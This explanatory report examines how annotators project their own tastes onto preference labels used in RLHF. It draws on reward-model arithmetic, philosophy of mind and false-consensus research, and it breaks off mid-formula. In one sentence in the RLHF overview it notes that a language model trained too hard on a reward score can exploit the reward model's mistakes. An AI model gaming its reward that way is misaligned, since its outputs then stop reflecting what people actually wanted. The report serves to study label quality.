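# Annotators projecting their own judgements onto preference labels, and how to detect it

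## What a preference label records, and whose judgement it stands for

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two or more responses from an AI model is better. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT pay people to produce these labels, then train their language models toward the kind of answer the raters pick. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, are often contractors and usually did not write the questions. They therefore often judge on someone else's behalf, either because the instructions tell them to or because the developer later treats their choices as those of users in general.

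Projection occurs when a rater's own judgement influences what they say another person or group would think. For example, a rater who dislikes long answers may report that users dislike them too. Projection is hard to detect from the labels alone because a label records a choice, usually without the reason for it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers use most preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF is now one of several kinds of training that come after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.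 Another kind rewards the model for answers that a program can verify as correct. Preference training, according to Lambert, mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and people's tastes differ on these qualities.

The details are easiest to follow in an early and influential case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models with about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking breaks down into pairs: six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models*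 (2025) traces to a paper of 1952:

probability that the rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point for A raises that to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

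In the last step, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting version, because a model trained too hard on the score can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

This arithmetic uses only which response won. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind it, which is that for any prompt, one response has a fixed probability of beating another, and disagreement among raters is noise around that value. If so, more labels bring the reward model closer to the right answer. But the formula doesn't specify whose preference the probability describes.

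### Three questions a rater may be answering

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better, an example that Lambert uses to show differences in format. One response is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other is a structured plan, with steps for tonight, daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. A rater who has to choose could be answering any of these:

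- Which response do I prefer?
- Which response does the developer's policy favour?
- Which response would other people prefer, such as the users who ask about sleep?

The same person can give a different answer to each question. A rater might like the single sentence, know that the developer's guidelines call for the advice about clinicians, and expect most people who sleep badly to want the whole plan.

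OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared personal preference with policy. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses by the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concedes that the figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation. Even so, asking people which response they prefer, rather than which one the policy favours, would give a developer a different answer in roughly a fifth of cases.

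Ordinary labelling projects tend not to separate the questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, follow the researchers' instructions about truthfulness and harm, and use their own best judgement for the rest. They acknowledge that the contractors were not the users and could misjudge what a user wanted.

An experiment on hate speech suggests that careful wording of the question does little on its own. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 annotators into three equal groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short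 definition. Annotators with the full guidelines agreed with one another about 94 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 73 per cent in each of the other groups. Those two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members.

Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The annotators' disagreement shows that they had not converged on a shared standard, but it doesn't show what each of them used instead. The annotators also didn't compare chatbot responses. Still, the finding suggests that developers who ask raters about a standard but say little about what it is may get the raters' own views instead.

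### What the developer wants the label for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) takes the developer's perspective and distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgements could be meant to play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Annotators should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with.

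When annotation serves as evidence, an annotator's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, either about a matter of fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or about what some community believes or prefers. Designers who ignored this evidence because it contradicted their views would be acting irrationally.

In the least familiar role, authority, annotators have some standing to decide how the system should behave, and their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken. A single contractor doesn't have that standing, but Coyne suggests that a random or representative group can acquire it, as a kind of small legislature, provided the organisation consents.

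The roles need different pipelines. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to a choice between a short answer and a detailed one, with sample questions adapted from his wording.

| Role of the rater | Suitable question | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits our policy? | Designers' own labels on test items; agreement among raters | A single winner is usually enough |
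| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which answer is accurate? | Agreement among raters | A single winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about preferences | Which answer would most users prefer? | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement among raters | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | Which answer should the system give? | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement among raters | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the default |

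Agreement among raters is a sensible check when they are all supposed to apply the same standard, but not when the aim is to capture how views vary across a population, because there is then no reason to expect them to agree. The purpose of the labels also determines how to combine them. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters pick the detailed answer. If they are all applying a single company policy, the designers can treat the other 40 as mistaken. But if the labels are meant to show what a population prefers, a majority vote would discard the 60–40 split that the designers set out to measure.

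Coyne also briefly distinguishes two ways annotators can supply evidence about a community's preferences. They may be good at detecting what the community thinks, or they may simply belong to a representative pool. The developer should ask detectors what other people would choose, but should ask pool members what they themselves would choose and generalise by counting their answers. Only detectors can project, because pool members make no prediction about anyone. A developer can therefore check detectors by comparing their predictions with what users themselves choose, a check that agreement among raters does not provide.

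Extension is also a question about other people, the designers. The roles can nest, because designers may have no view of their own about length and want whatever users want. In that case, Coyne would have them select annotators who are good at judging what users want. He treats style as largely for the designers to decide, but allows that annotators may know things about customers that the designers do not.

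Coyne calls it "fragmentation" when instructions are too vague to convey a role, so that some annotators try to match the designers, others apply an independent standard, and others decide for themselves. He finds this problem in InstructGPT's broad request for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs, and suspects that it affects many if not most instructions in the literature. He bases this on reading published documents, and calls for empirical work on how instructions affect what annotators do.

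### Own, predicted and target judgement

A rater who likes short answers might label responses for users who like detailed ones. Her own judgement is that the short answer is better. The target judgement is what the users think, which is that the detailed answer is better. The predicted judgement is what she says the users would think, and it may match her own judgement, the target judgement or neither.

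Projection is the influence of a rater's own judgement on her prediction of someone else's. Its strength is the projection weight, w, which is how much the predicted judgement changes for each one-point change in her own judgement when the target judgement stays the same. For example, on a scale from −10 (the short answer is much better) to +10 (the detailed answer is much better), the users' judgement, which is the target, is +6. The rater's own judgement is −4, and she predicts that the users' is +1. If her own judgement had been +4, she would have predicted +5. Her prediction moves by four points when her own judgement moves by eight, so w is 0.5. If w were zero, her own judgement would not affect her prediction.

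A wrong prediction therefore isn't enough to establish projection. The rater might think, because of bad information, that most users read on their phones in a hurry. A colleague who loves long answers but shares that belief would make the same prediction, so w would be zero even though both were wrong about the users.

(The direction of the example is arbitrary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and lists among the common errors in preference data a bias toward longer answers, which look more helpful.)

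Whether this rater has made a mistake in picking the short answer depends on what the developer asked her. If the question was "Which do you prefer?", her label is correct, and she cannot have projected because she wasn't predicting anyone else's preference. If the developer then trains a chatbot on her label as though it came from the users, the chatbot will learn to give answers that are too short for them. In that case, the developer made the mistake by assuming that raters and users share a taste.

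If the question is "Which would our users prefer?" and the rater picks the short answer because she likes it, she has projected her taste onto the users, and her label misdescribes them. Her choice may still be reasonable, since a person who knows nothing else about the users may do worse by ignoring her own taste. If the question is about policy and the designers want brevity, the short answer is the right label whatever the users like. But if the designers want thoroughness and her own taste leads her to assume they want brevity, she has projected onto the designers.

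The reward model is the same whether the rater or the developer is at fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of users prefer the detailed answer, but 80 per cent of the raters' labels favour the short one. By the formula above, a reward model fitted to the users' own choices would score the detailed answer about 0.85 points higher. One fitted to the raters' labels would score the short answer about 1.39 points higher, and further training would push the chatbot toward brevity. The figure is 1.39 whether the raters faithfully reported their own taste or projected it onto the users. Analysing the scores cannot separate the two cases, so a developer has to know what question the raters thought they were answering.

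Even the raters are often unclear about what their labels record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They also question whether raters always have a settled judgement of their own to project. Survey researchers have long found that people answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adds that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. Where preferences are not stable,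 measuring the rater's own judgement only once gives a poor baseline for measuring w.

Researchers sometimes ask the same person for their own judgement and for a prediction of someone else's. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), annotators read a post that stated an opinion, together with one comment by a human and one by the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. They said whether they agreed with each comment, and then which was more likely to change the opinion holder's view. In 33 of 100 cases, the annotator agreed only with the GPT comment, and in 31 of those they predicted that it would be more persuasive. In nine cases, the annotator agreed only with the human comment, and in six of those they predicted that it would be more persuasive. In the other 58 cases, the annotator agreed with both comments or neither, and in 49 of those they predicted that the GPT comment would be more persuasive.

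The predictions leaned toward the comments the annotators agreed with, but nine cases is very few, and persuading someone is a different task from answering a user's question. The counts also don't include the opinion holders' own judgements of the two comments. Annotators may have projected their own agreement onto the opinion holders, or they may have agreed with a comment because it was well argued and reasonably predicted that it would persuade for the same reason.

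## Do people predict others from their own judgement or from knowledge of others?

An annotator who expects a comment to persuade a stranger may have noticed that it persuaded her and assumed that it would persuade him too. Or she may have drawn on what she believes about people like him, for example that they distrust statistics and respond to personal stories. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about which of these methods people use to predict one another. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, dates the current form of the argument to two 1986 papers, one by Jane Heal and one by Robert Gordon.

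Heal and Gordon defend simulation theory, the view that people use their own minds as models of other minds. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that people apply a body of beliefs about how others think. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain the difference with an aeronautical engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from a textbook or test a model in a wind tunnel. The calculation is only as good as her knowledge of aerodynamics, whereas for the test she only needs to know which features of the plane to copy. In simulation theory, a person's own mind plays the role of the model plane.

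### Running one's own mind for someone else

Gordon predicts what he would do if he heard footsteps in his basement by pretending that he hears them. He otherwise relies on what he actually believes, including that the sound would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. He then decides what to do as he would in real life, but without acting, and the decision becomes his prediction. To predict what another person would do, he follows the same procedure after adjusting for relevant differences. For example, if she knows that a plumber is working in the basement, he has to pretend to know it too.

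Alvin Goldman, another defender of simulation, says that for this to work, the predictor has to start from mental states like the other person's, and both have to reach decisions from those states by the same process. The predictor doesn't have to know how the process works. This is the view's main attraction, because most people know very little about how minds reach decisions, yet they predict one another fairly well.

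Gordon also cites chess players, who report that they picture the board from the opponent's side and treat the opposing pieces as their own. Stich and Nichols give such reports little weight, because imagining something vividly doesn't show that a person is simulating. When asked how many windows their house has, most people imagine walking from room to room and counting, but they are still drawing on stored knowledge of the house.

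A rater can simulate a user without projecting. A rater who likes short answers could imagine being a user who has slept badly for a month and wants to try everything. If she replaces her own wishes with that user's, her own taste doesn't affect her prediction, and the projection weight w is zero. She projects when she keeps some wish or belief of her own in the simulation. Gordon calls the extreme case, in which the predictor makes no adjustments, "total projection".

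In a well-known experiment by Wimmer and Perner, young children predict what someone else will do partly from their own knowledge. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but children of three to four point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. According to Davies, supporters of both theories can explain the result. Stich and Nichols point out that the younger children don't want the chocolate themselves, so they adopt Maxi's desire correctly and carry over only their own belief. An adult rater could similarly take on the user's question but judge the answers by her own taste.

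### Predicting which sentences sound right

Paul Harris, a psychologist who defends the simulation view, offers a thought experiment that resembles a labelling task (quoted in Stich and Nichols, 1995, *Second Thoughts on Simulation*). An experimenter shows English speakers a series of sentences, some grammatical and some not, and records which ones they accept. He then asks you what most of those speakers decided about each sentence. You get almost all of them right. When he asks you to explain your answers, you point to the same faulty constructions as the speakers did.

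Harris argues that you read each sentence, asked yourself whether it sounded grammatical, and assumed that other speakers would judge it the same way for the same reasons. If your success came from knowledge of other people, you would need two sets of grammatical rules, one for judging sentences yourself and another for working out how English speakers judge them, and both would have to give the same verdict every time. Harris finds this hard to believe, and so do Stich and Nichols, who are among the most persistent critics of the simulation view. Harris simply assumes that you would score highly, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing badly.

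You would do well because speakers of a language share most of its grammar. If the speakers instead came from a region where people say "I might could help", you would reject that sentence and wrongly predict that they had rejected it too. You would have followed the same steps as before and seen no sign of a mistake. People's tastes in chatbot answers vary much more than their grammar.

Stich and Nichols accept Harris's account of the example but point out that the predictor doesn't need to pretend anything. He puts himself in the same situation as the speakers and notes his own reaction. They call this "actual-situation-simulation" in a later paper, *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), and give further examples. If you want to know how an Ames room, a distorted room in which a dog can look larger than a man, will look to the next visitor, you can look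 through the viewing window yourself. If you want to know what sum a colleague will get for 123 + 456 + 789, you can add up the numbers.

Other predictions do require pretence, or a substitute for it. Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and he has just learned that Maria is Italian. To predict what he will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta, you can't simply consult your own opinion, because you don't share his belief about Italians. Perhaps you feed Sven's beliefs into your own reasoning and attribute the conclusion to him, or perhaps you apply what you know about how people reason. Stich and Nichols don't commit to either explanation.

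A person who labels responses on behalf of users can do part of what Harris's predictor does, because she can read the same response as a user and notice how it strikes her. But the user's situation also includes his beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols stress this with the example of a man who believes in ginseng because his herbalist vouched for it. To be in that man's situation, you would have to believe the herbalist as well as visit him. Reading the response therefore puts the rater in only part of the user's situation, and she has to supply the rest by pretending to share his beliefs and desires or by knowing something about him.

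### Knowing things about other people

In theory-theory, the beliefs people use to predict others don't have to resemble a scientific theory, and people don't have to be able to state them. Stich and Nichols compare them with knowledge of cooking or of what counts as polite. The beliefs can be rules of thumb, such as "people who ask a one-line question want a short reply", or stereotypes about what the members of a group are like.

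The view is most convincing when people predict reactions they could not have themselves. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, imagine Pam, who follows an exotic New Age religion, and Jack, an atheist who knows almost nothing about it. Jack learns three of Pam's beliefs about their acquaintance Sam, expressed in words like "bekong" and "debinate" that mean nothing to him, and he cannot tell whether she also believes that Sam will lose his "Clear". After learning four more of her beliefs, he can work out the answer, although all her beliefs still strike him as nonsense. He needed more information about Pam, and his own views on religion would not have helped. Heal replies that Jack still grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts and to that extent is thinking along with her. That is fair, but he uses none of his own opinions about the subject.

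A rater can be in Jack's position. For example, a rater who has never worked in a pharmacy may have no reaction of her own to a table of drug interactions but still know that pharmacists want one.

Someone who predicts others from beliefs about them will sometimes lack a belief the prediction requires. In a 1997 example from Stich and Nichols, Nichols predicts who Stich would take to be president if Bill Clinton died. Even if Nichols relies on a theory of how people draw conclusions, he has to know whether Stich believes that the vice-president takes over and that Al Gore is vice-president, and the two have never discussed it. Presumably Nichols assumes that Stich believes what he himself believes. Stich and Nichols say that this default is about the only serious proposal for how a theory-user could fill such gaps. So a rater who predicts users entirely from her beliefs about them may still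 project wherever she has no relevant belief about them.

### The argument from mistaken predictions

In 1992, Stich and Nichols proposed a test that should separate the two views. Human decision-making has quirks that most people have never heard of. A person who predicts from beliefs about minds will miss these quirks. A person who simulates should get them right even if she has never heard of them, because her own mind has the same quirks. Similarly, a model plane will stall in a wind tunnel even if the engineer doesn't understand stalling. Predictions that go wrong because the predictor is ignorant or mistaken about how minds work are called "cognitively penetrable". Stich and Nichols argued that people's everyday predictions are like this, citing three experiments from social psychology.

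In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of several garments without knowing that they were identical. They strongly favoured the garments on the right, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. Few people who imagine themselves in the shop expect this. In another experiment, Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. Buyers who were handed a ticket sold it for an average of $1.96, while those who had picked their own wanted $8.67. Stich described this experiment to several large undergraduate classes, and almost nobody predicted the difference. In the third, experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the evidence was false. People still believed they had the ability, which surprised even the psychologists who had been running such experiments for years.

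Harris replied that the predictors had simulated the wrong situation. People in the suicide-note experiment believed the feedback for a while before they learned the truth. A student who hears the whole story at once never believes the feedback, so he has no belief to hold on to. This is a good objection, partly because it can be tested. Stich and Nichols, in what they admit was not a controlled study, gave a handful of students the information in two stages, and most still predicted wrongly. They also cite an experiment by Bierbrauer, in which observers watched a re-enactment of Milgram's obedience study where the participant delivered the maximum electric shock to a supposed victim. The observers greatly underestimated how far other people would obey, even when they had played the participant's role themselves.

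The most telling evidence comes from Loewenstein and Adler's experiment with mugs. People who own a mug usually want more money to give it up than other people would accept instead of receiving one. Loewenstein and Adler let people examine an engraved mug, then asked them to imagine owning it and name the lowest price at which they would sell. Shortly afterwards, the participants received such a mug and a real offer for it, and they asked for more than they had predicted. It is hard to attribute this error to poor information, since they had just handled the mug and were predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead.

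The lottery case is weaker. Stich and Nichols add an experiment in which people watched a video of a buyer who either chose a ticket or received one, and didn't expect the chooser to ask a higher price for it. But they note that Kühberger and colleagues had questioned whether Langer's effect can be replicated. If choosing a ticket makes no difference to the price, everyone who predicted no difference was right, and the case is no evidence against simulation.

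### Heal's reply

Heal agrees that mere ignorance about minds should not spoil a simulation that starts from the right inputs and runs smoothly, but she argues that a false belief can. Suppose you simulate a woman's decision about a job offer and conclude, correctly, that she will turn it down. If you have also heard that a friend who knows her well expects her to accept, you may discard your conclusion. Your beliefs can also interfere during the simulation, for instance by making you angry when she is calm, or by making you stop before you think of a consideration that she will remember if she thinks long enough.

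Stich and Nichols add a case in which the belief makes the inputs to the simulation wrong. In their example, you wrongly think that all devout Catholics expect to go to hell if they work in a hospital that performs abortions. The woman is a devout Catholic and the job offer comes from such a hospital, so you simulate a dilemma that she doesn't have.

Nichols and Stich conceded in 1997 that they had been wrong to call simulation immune to the predictor's beliefs. Neither side thinks that a predictor's beliefs or moods explain the mistaken predictions about mugs and lottery tickets, because nobody has identified one that would. Still, by 1998 Nichols and Stich agreed with Heal that cognitive penetrability cannot decide between accounts of how people predict others.

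Heal's point applies to preference labels. A rater who wrongly believes that most users are in a hurry may carefully imagine being a hurried user and conclude that users want the short answer. Her mistake comes from a false belief about users, even though she used simulation to predict what they want.

### Simulation with limits

Heal's proposed explanation for the mug findings is that pretend beliefs and desires trigger only rational trains of thought. Owning a mug doesn't make it better, so the owner's attachment isn't rational, and pretending to own one doesn't produce that attachment.

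Stich and Nichols reply that Heal stretches the word "rational" to fit the results. They compare the mugs with a story that Kahneman and Tversky gave to their subjects. Two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other left late, only five minutes ago. When asked who is more upset, 96 per cent of subjects chose the traveller who had missed his flight by five minutes. They are probably right, although both men are equally stranded and neither could have done anything about it. Heal has to count this traveller's extra distress as rational enough to simulate, but not the mug owner's attachment. Stich and Nichols see no reason for the distinction except that people predict the distress and fail to predict the attachment.

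They keep the rest of her idea. In their restricted version of simulation, some mental processes respond to pretend beliefs and desires and others respond only to real ones, and it takes experiments to find out which. They call this perhaps the most plausible form of simulation yet proposed. They admit the drawback that a simulation theorist can now explain any failed prediction by saying that the process involved doesn't respond to pretence. Theory-theorists could already do the same by saying that the predictor's beliefs were incomplete, so ordinary mistakes no longer count against either side.

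Stich and Nichols suggest studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If people predict others by simulation, that impairment should also make their predictions worse. If they predict from beliefs about others, someone might make bizarre decisions and still predict other people normally.

Restricted simulation also suggests a kind of error that labelling projects would find hard to avoid. A calm, well-rested rater can imagine being awake at three in the morning, but she may not feel the impatience that would make a real insomniac skip a ten-point plan. Her colleagues would have the same trouble, whatever kinds of answers they prefer.

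### Starting from oneself and adjusting

This evidence is compatible with people using more than one process. Davies mentions that they might generate a guess by simulation and then use a theory to evaluate it. Epley and colleagues proposed another combination in 2004, in which people start from their own perspective and adjust it toward the other person's, but tend not to adjust far enough.

A simple formula, which uses the report's own terms rather than theirs, shows how this would produce projection:

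predicted judgement = own judgement + a × (judgement the evidence suggests − own judgement)

Here a is the share of the distance that the person covers. If a is 0, she makes no adjustment and her prediction is total projection. If a is 1, her own judgement has no effect on her prediction. In the earlier example, where negative numbers favour the short answer, a rater at −4 predicted +1 for users at +6. She covered half the distance, so w was 0.5. In general, w equals 1 − a, as long as her evidence doesn't depend on her taste.

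If adjusting takes effort, w can vary for the same rater. She would adjust less from her own view when she is tired or paid by the item, and more when she has a reason to be accurate.

Psychologists have considered adjustment as one of several explanations for the false consensus effect, the finding that people who hold a view think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. In *Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*, Welborn, Gunter and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 students while they estimated the typical student's attitudes at their university on issues ranging from abortion rights to daily flossing. The researchers used only issues on which a student differed from the average by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so that an estimate close to the student's own view would be clearly wrong. Students with more activity in a region linked to emotion regulation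 made estimates that leaned less toward their own attitudes, which fits the idea that people have to hold back their own view. Students with more activity in regions linked to reward made estimates that leaned more toward their own attitudes, which fits the idea that people enjoy thinking others agree with them. Both findings are tentative because they are correlations across only 28 people.

Daniel Ames, also in 2004, proposed that people project onto those who seem similar to themselves and rely on stereotypes for those who seem different. The same rater could then have a high w for one group of users and a low w for another. For example, a young professional would consult her own taste to predict what other young professionals want from a chatbot, but her taste would matter little when she predicts what retired farmers want, because she would rely on a belief that farmers like plain, brief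 answers.

As an invented example, suppose w is 0.8 for the young professionals and 0.2 for the farmers. If two raters' own judgements are −4 and +4, their predictions would differ by 6.4 points for the young professionals but only 1.6 for the farmers. Their closer agreement about the farmers would not mean that they knew more about farmers. The rater's sense of similarity may also mislead her. She may share the farmers' taste, in which case her own judgement is good evidence that she ignores, or she may have nothing in common with other young professionals except a job.

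### Stereotypes and hate-speech labels

Researchers have found a link between raters' stereotypes and their labels in at least one annotation task. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,228 American adults and analysed the answers of the 857 who passed checks that they understood the task. Participants first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and communists, on scales from 1 to 8. The researchers averaged the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a warmth score, and used the intelligence rating as a competence score. Participants then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and decided whether each post met a short definition of hate speech. Trained annotators had already disagreed about these posts.

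Participants labelled more posts about a group as hateful when they thought the group was more competent, by about 3 per cent for each point on the scale. If this holds across the whole scale, a participant who would label three of the seven posts as hateful when rating a group at 1 would label about 3.7 when rating it at 8. Davani and colleagues also report that participants who saw a group as more competent disagreed less with others about posts that mentioned it. The odds of disagreement were about 25 per cent lower for each point. Perceived warmth had no significant relationship with either the number of posts labelled hateful or disagreement.

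This effect is modest and correlational. Participants were applying a definition, not predicting what others would think, so the result doesn't show that people predict others from stereotypes. It does show that beliefs about a group can correlate with labels even when the instructions supply a standard and don't ask about those beliefs. A participant's rating of a group could equally be called their own judgement, since it is what they personally think of those people. The distinction between using one's own judgement and using a belief about others is therefore unclear here, as it probably is in much annotation.

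An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), includes a companion study of 18 trained annotators. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name is associated with words for competence in English Wikipedia, rather than by asking the annotators. Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with a stronger association, which matches the survey. But those posts were less likely to receive a majority label of hate speech, which is the opposite of what the survey found. Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators don't see groups such as white people as targets of hate, which would be a belief the annotators share. People on Gab may also write fewer hateful posts about such groups, in which case the annotators were right.

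### The errors that each view predicts

Suppose the two raters whose own judgements are −4 and +4 both predict the judgement of users whose actual judgement is +6. Both raters also falsely believe that users are in a hurry, which on its own would suggest a judgement of −2. The table shows their predictions under three ways of making them.

| How the raters predict | Rater at −4 | Rater at +4 | w |
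|---|---|---|---|
| From their own judgement, with no adjustment | −4 | +4 | 1 |
| From the shared belief about users | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| From their own judgement, adjusted halfway to the belief | −3 | +1 | 0.5 |

If the two raters consult only themselves, one prediction is off by ten points and the other by two, and a developer who knew their tastes could predict which would be further off. If they apply the shared belief instead, both predictions are off by eight points, and knowing their tastes wouldn't help the developer. If they adjust halfway toward the shared belief, the predictions are off by nine points and five. Both are then too low because of the belief, and they differ because of the raters' tastes.

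Preference labels record much less than this, because raters usually only pick a winner. If raters adjust halfway, the rater at +4 picks the detailed answer, as the users would, even though her prediction is five points too low. If they rely only on the shared belief, both raters pick the short answer, so their labels agree.

These patterns are better evidence about w than about how a rater thinks. A rater who relies on beliefs about users, but fills the gaps with her own opinions, will make errors that follow her taste. Raters who simulate users skilfully, but all imagine the same wrong user, will make the same error. Stereotypes lead to shared errors only if the raters share the stereotypes, and Davani and colleagues' participants did not. For a developer who wants to know whether other raters would have produced different labels, how much a rater's own judgement influences her prediction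 matters more than how it does so.

Errors that follow the raters' tastes do not prove projection either. A rater who likes short answers may work among people who also like them, and may reasonably have concluded from this that most people do. Her predictions would then lean toward her own taste even if that taste had no influence on them.

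## When using one's own judgement as evidence is sound, and when it is a bias

People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is. Psychologists have found this false consensus effect for many kinds of attitudes, habits and decisions, but they disagree about whether it is a mistake. A rater who knows little about the users can treat her own reaction as some evidence of theirs. The dispute is about how much weight that evidence deserves and whether people give it too much.

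### The sandwich-board experiments

The effect takes its name from *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), which reports four studies with students at Stanford. In the best known, an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". He told them they would get their course credit even if they refused. Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated how many others would agree.

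The 48 students who agreed estimated on average that 62 per cent would agree, and the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent, so both groups thought they were in the majority. In fact 60 per cent agreed, which means the students who agreed were almost exactly right and those who refused guessed far too low. Another 104 students only read about the request and said what they would have done. Those who said they would agree estimated 61 per cent on average, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the choice is real.

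The other two studies used questionnaires on a wider range of subjects. In one story, a supermarket asks a customer for permission to make a commercial from film of her praising the shop. Students who would have agreed thought that 76 per cent of their peers would too, while those who would have refused thought that 57 per cent would agree. When 80 students described themselves on 34 points, those who chose a description generally thought it was more common than the other students did, and this held for 32 of the points. For example, supporters of women's liberation thought that 57 per cent of college students shared their view, while everyone else estimated 33 per cent. For everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television, the differences were too small to be reliable.

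Ross and colleagues claim that people who make a choice think it is more common than other people do, even if they know they are in the minority. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he will estimate a higher number than other people do.

Later researchers have found the effect many times. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies in 1985 and found a moderate effect. It also describes a 2024 study of lobbyists and journalists, whose beliefs about public opinion leaned toward their own opinions. Both jobs depend on knowing what the public thinks, so professional experience evidently doesn't remove the effect.

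Ross and colleagues regarded the false consensus effect as a bias. Krueger and Clement (1994) summarise the reasoning in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. A person's own choice is a single case, so she should ignore it once she has other information about the group. And if two sets of people give different estimates of the same number, at least one set must be wrong.

### One's own answer as a sample of one

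But people can be wrong without reasoning badly. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined the data from Ross and colleagues and argued that the students were right to treat their own choices as evidence. A student who agreed to wear the sign had observed one student agreeing, and a student who refused had observed one refusing, so their estimates should have differed.

Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how different. Suppose a rater wants to know what share p of users prefer the detailed answer. She has no other information and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She also regards herself as a random member of the same population. If she finds that she prefers the detailed answer, high values of p become more probable, because a random person is more likely to have a preference that many people have. She should therefore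 weight each possible value of p in proportion to p. Her estimate is the weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

estimate = ∫ p × p dp ÷ ∫ p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

If she prefers the short answer, she weights each value by 1 − p instead, and estimates that 1/3 of users prefer the detailed one. The estimates of two raters who reason perfectly but prefer different answers will therefore differ by 33 points. Ross and colleagues found slightly smaller gaps, 29 points for the real sandwich board and 31 for the imaginary one.

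The same reasoning covers a rater who has seen some users' choices. If k out of n users preferred the detailed answer, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Her own preference adds one more case:

- If she prefers the detailed answer, she should estimate (k + 2)/(n + 3).
- If she prefers the short answer, she should estimate (k + 1)/(n + 3).

The gap is now 1/(n + 3), whatever k is. It falls to 25 percentage points after one user's choice, 17 after three and about 4 after 20.

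A preference label records only a choice, so it shows little about how much weight a rater gave her own taste. A rater who knows only her own preference should predict that most users agree with her, so her label will match that preference, although she should be only 75 per cent confident in the prediction. Once she has seen 20 users choose, her own taste should change her label only if they split ten to ten.

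Few people are as ignorant as this calculation assumes. In general, the gap depends on how uncertain they are about the share:

gap = variance of the possible shares ÷ (m × (1 − m))

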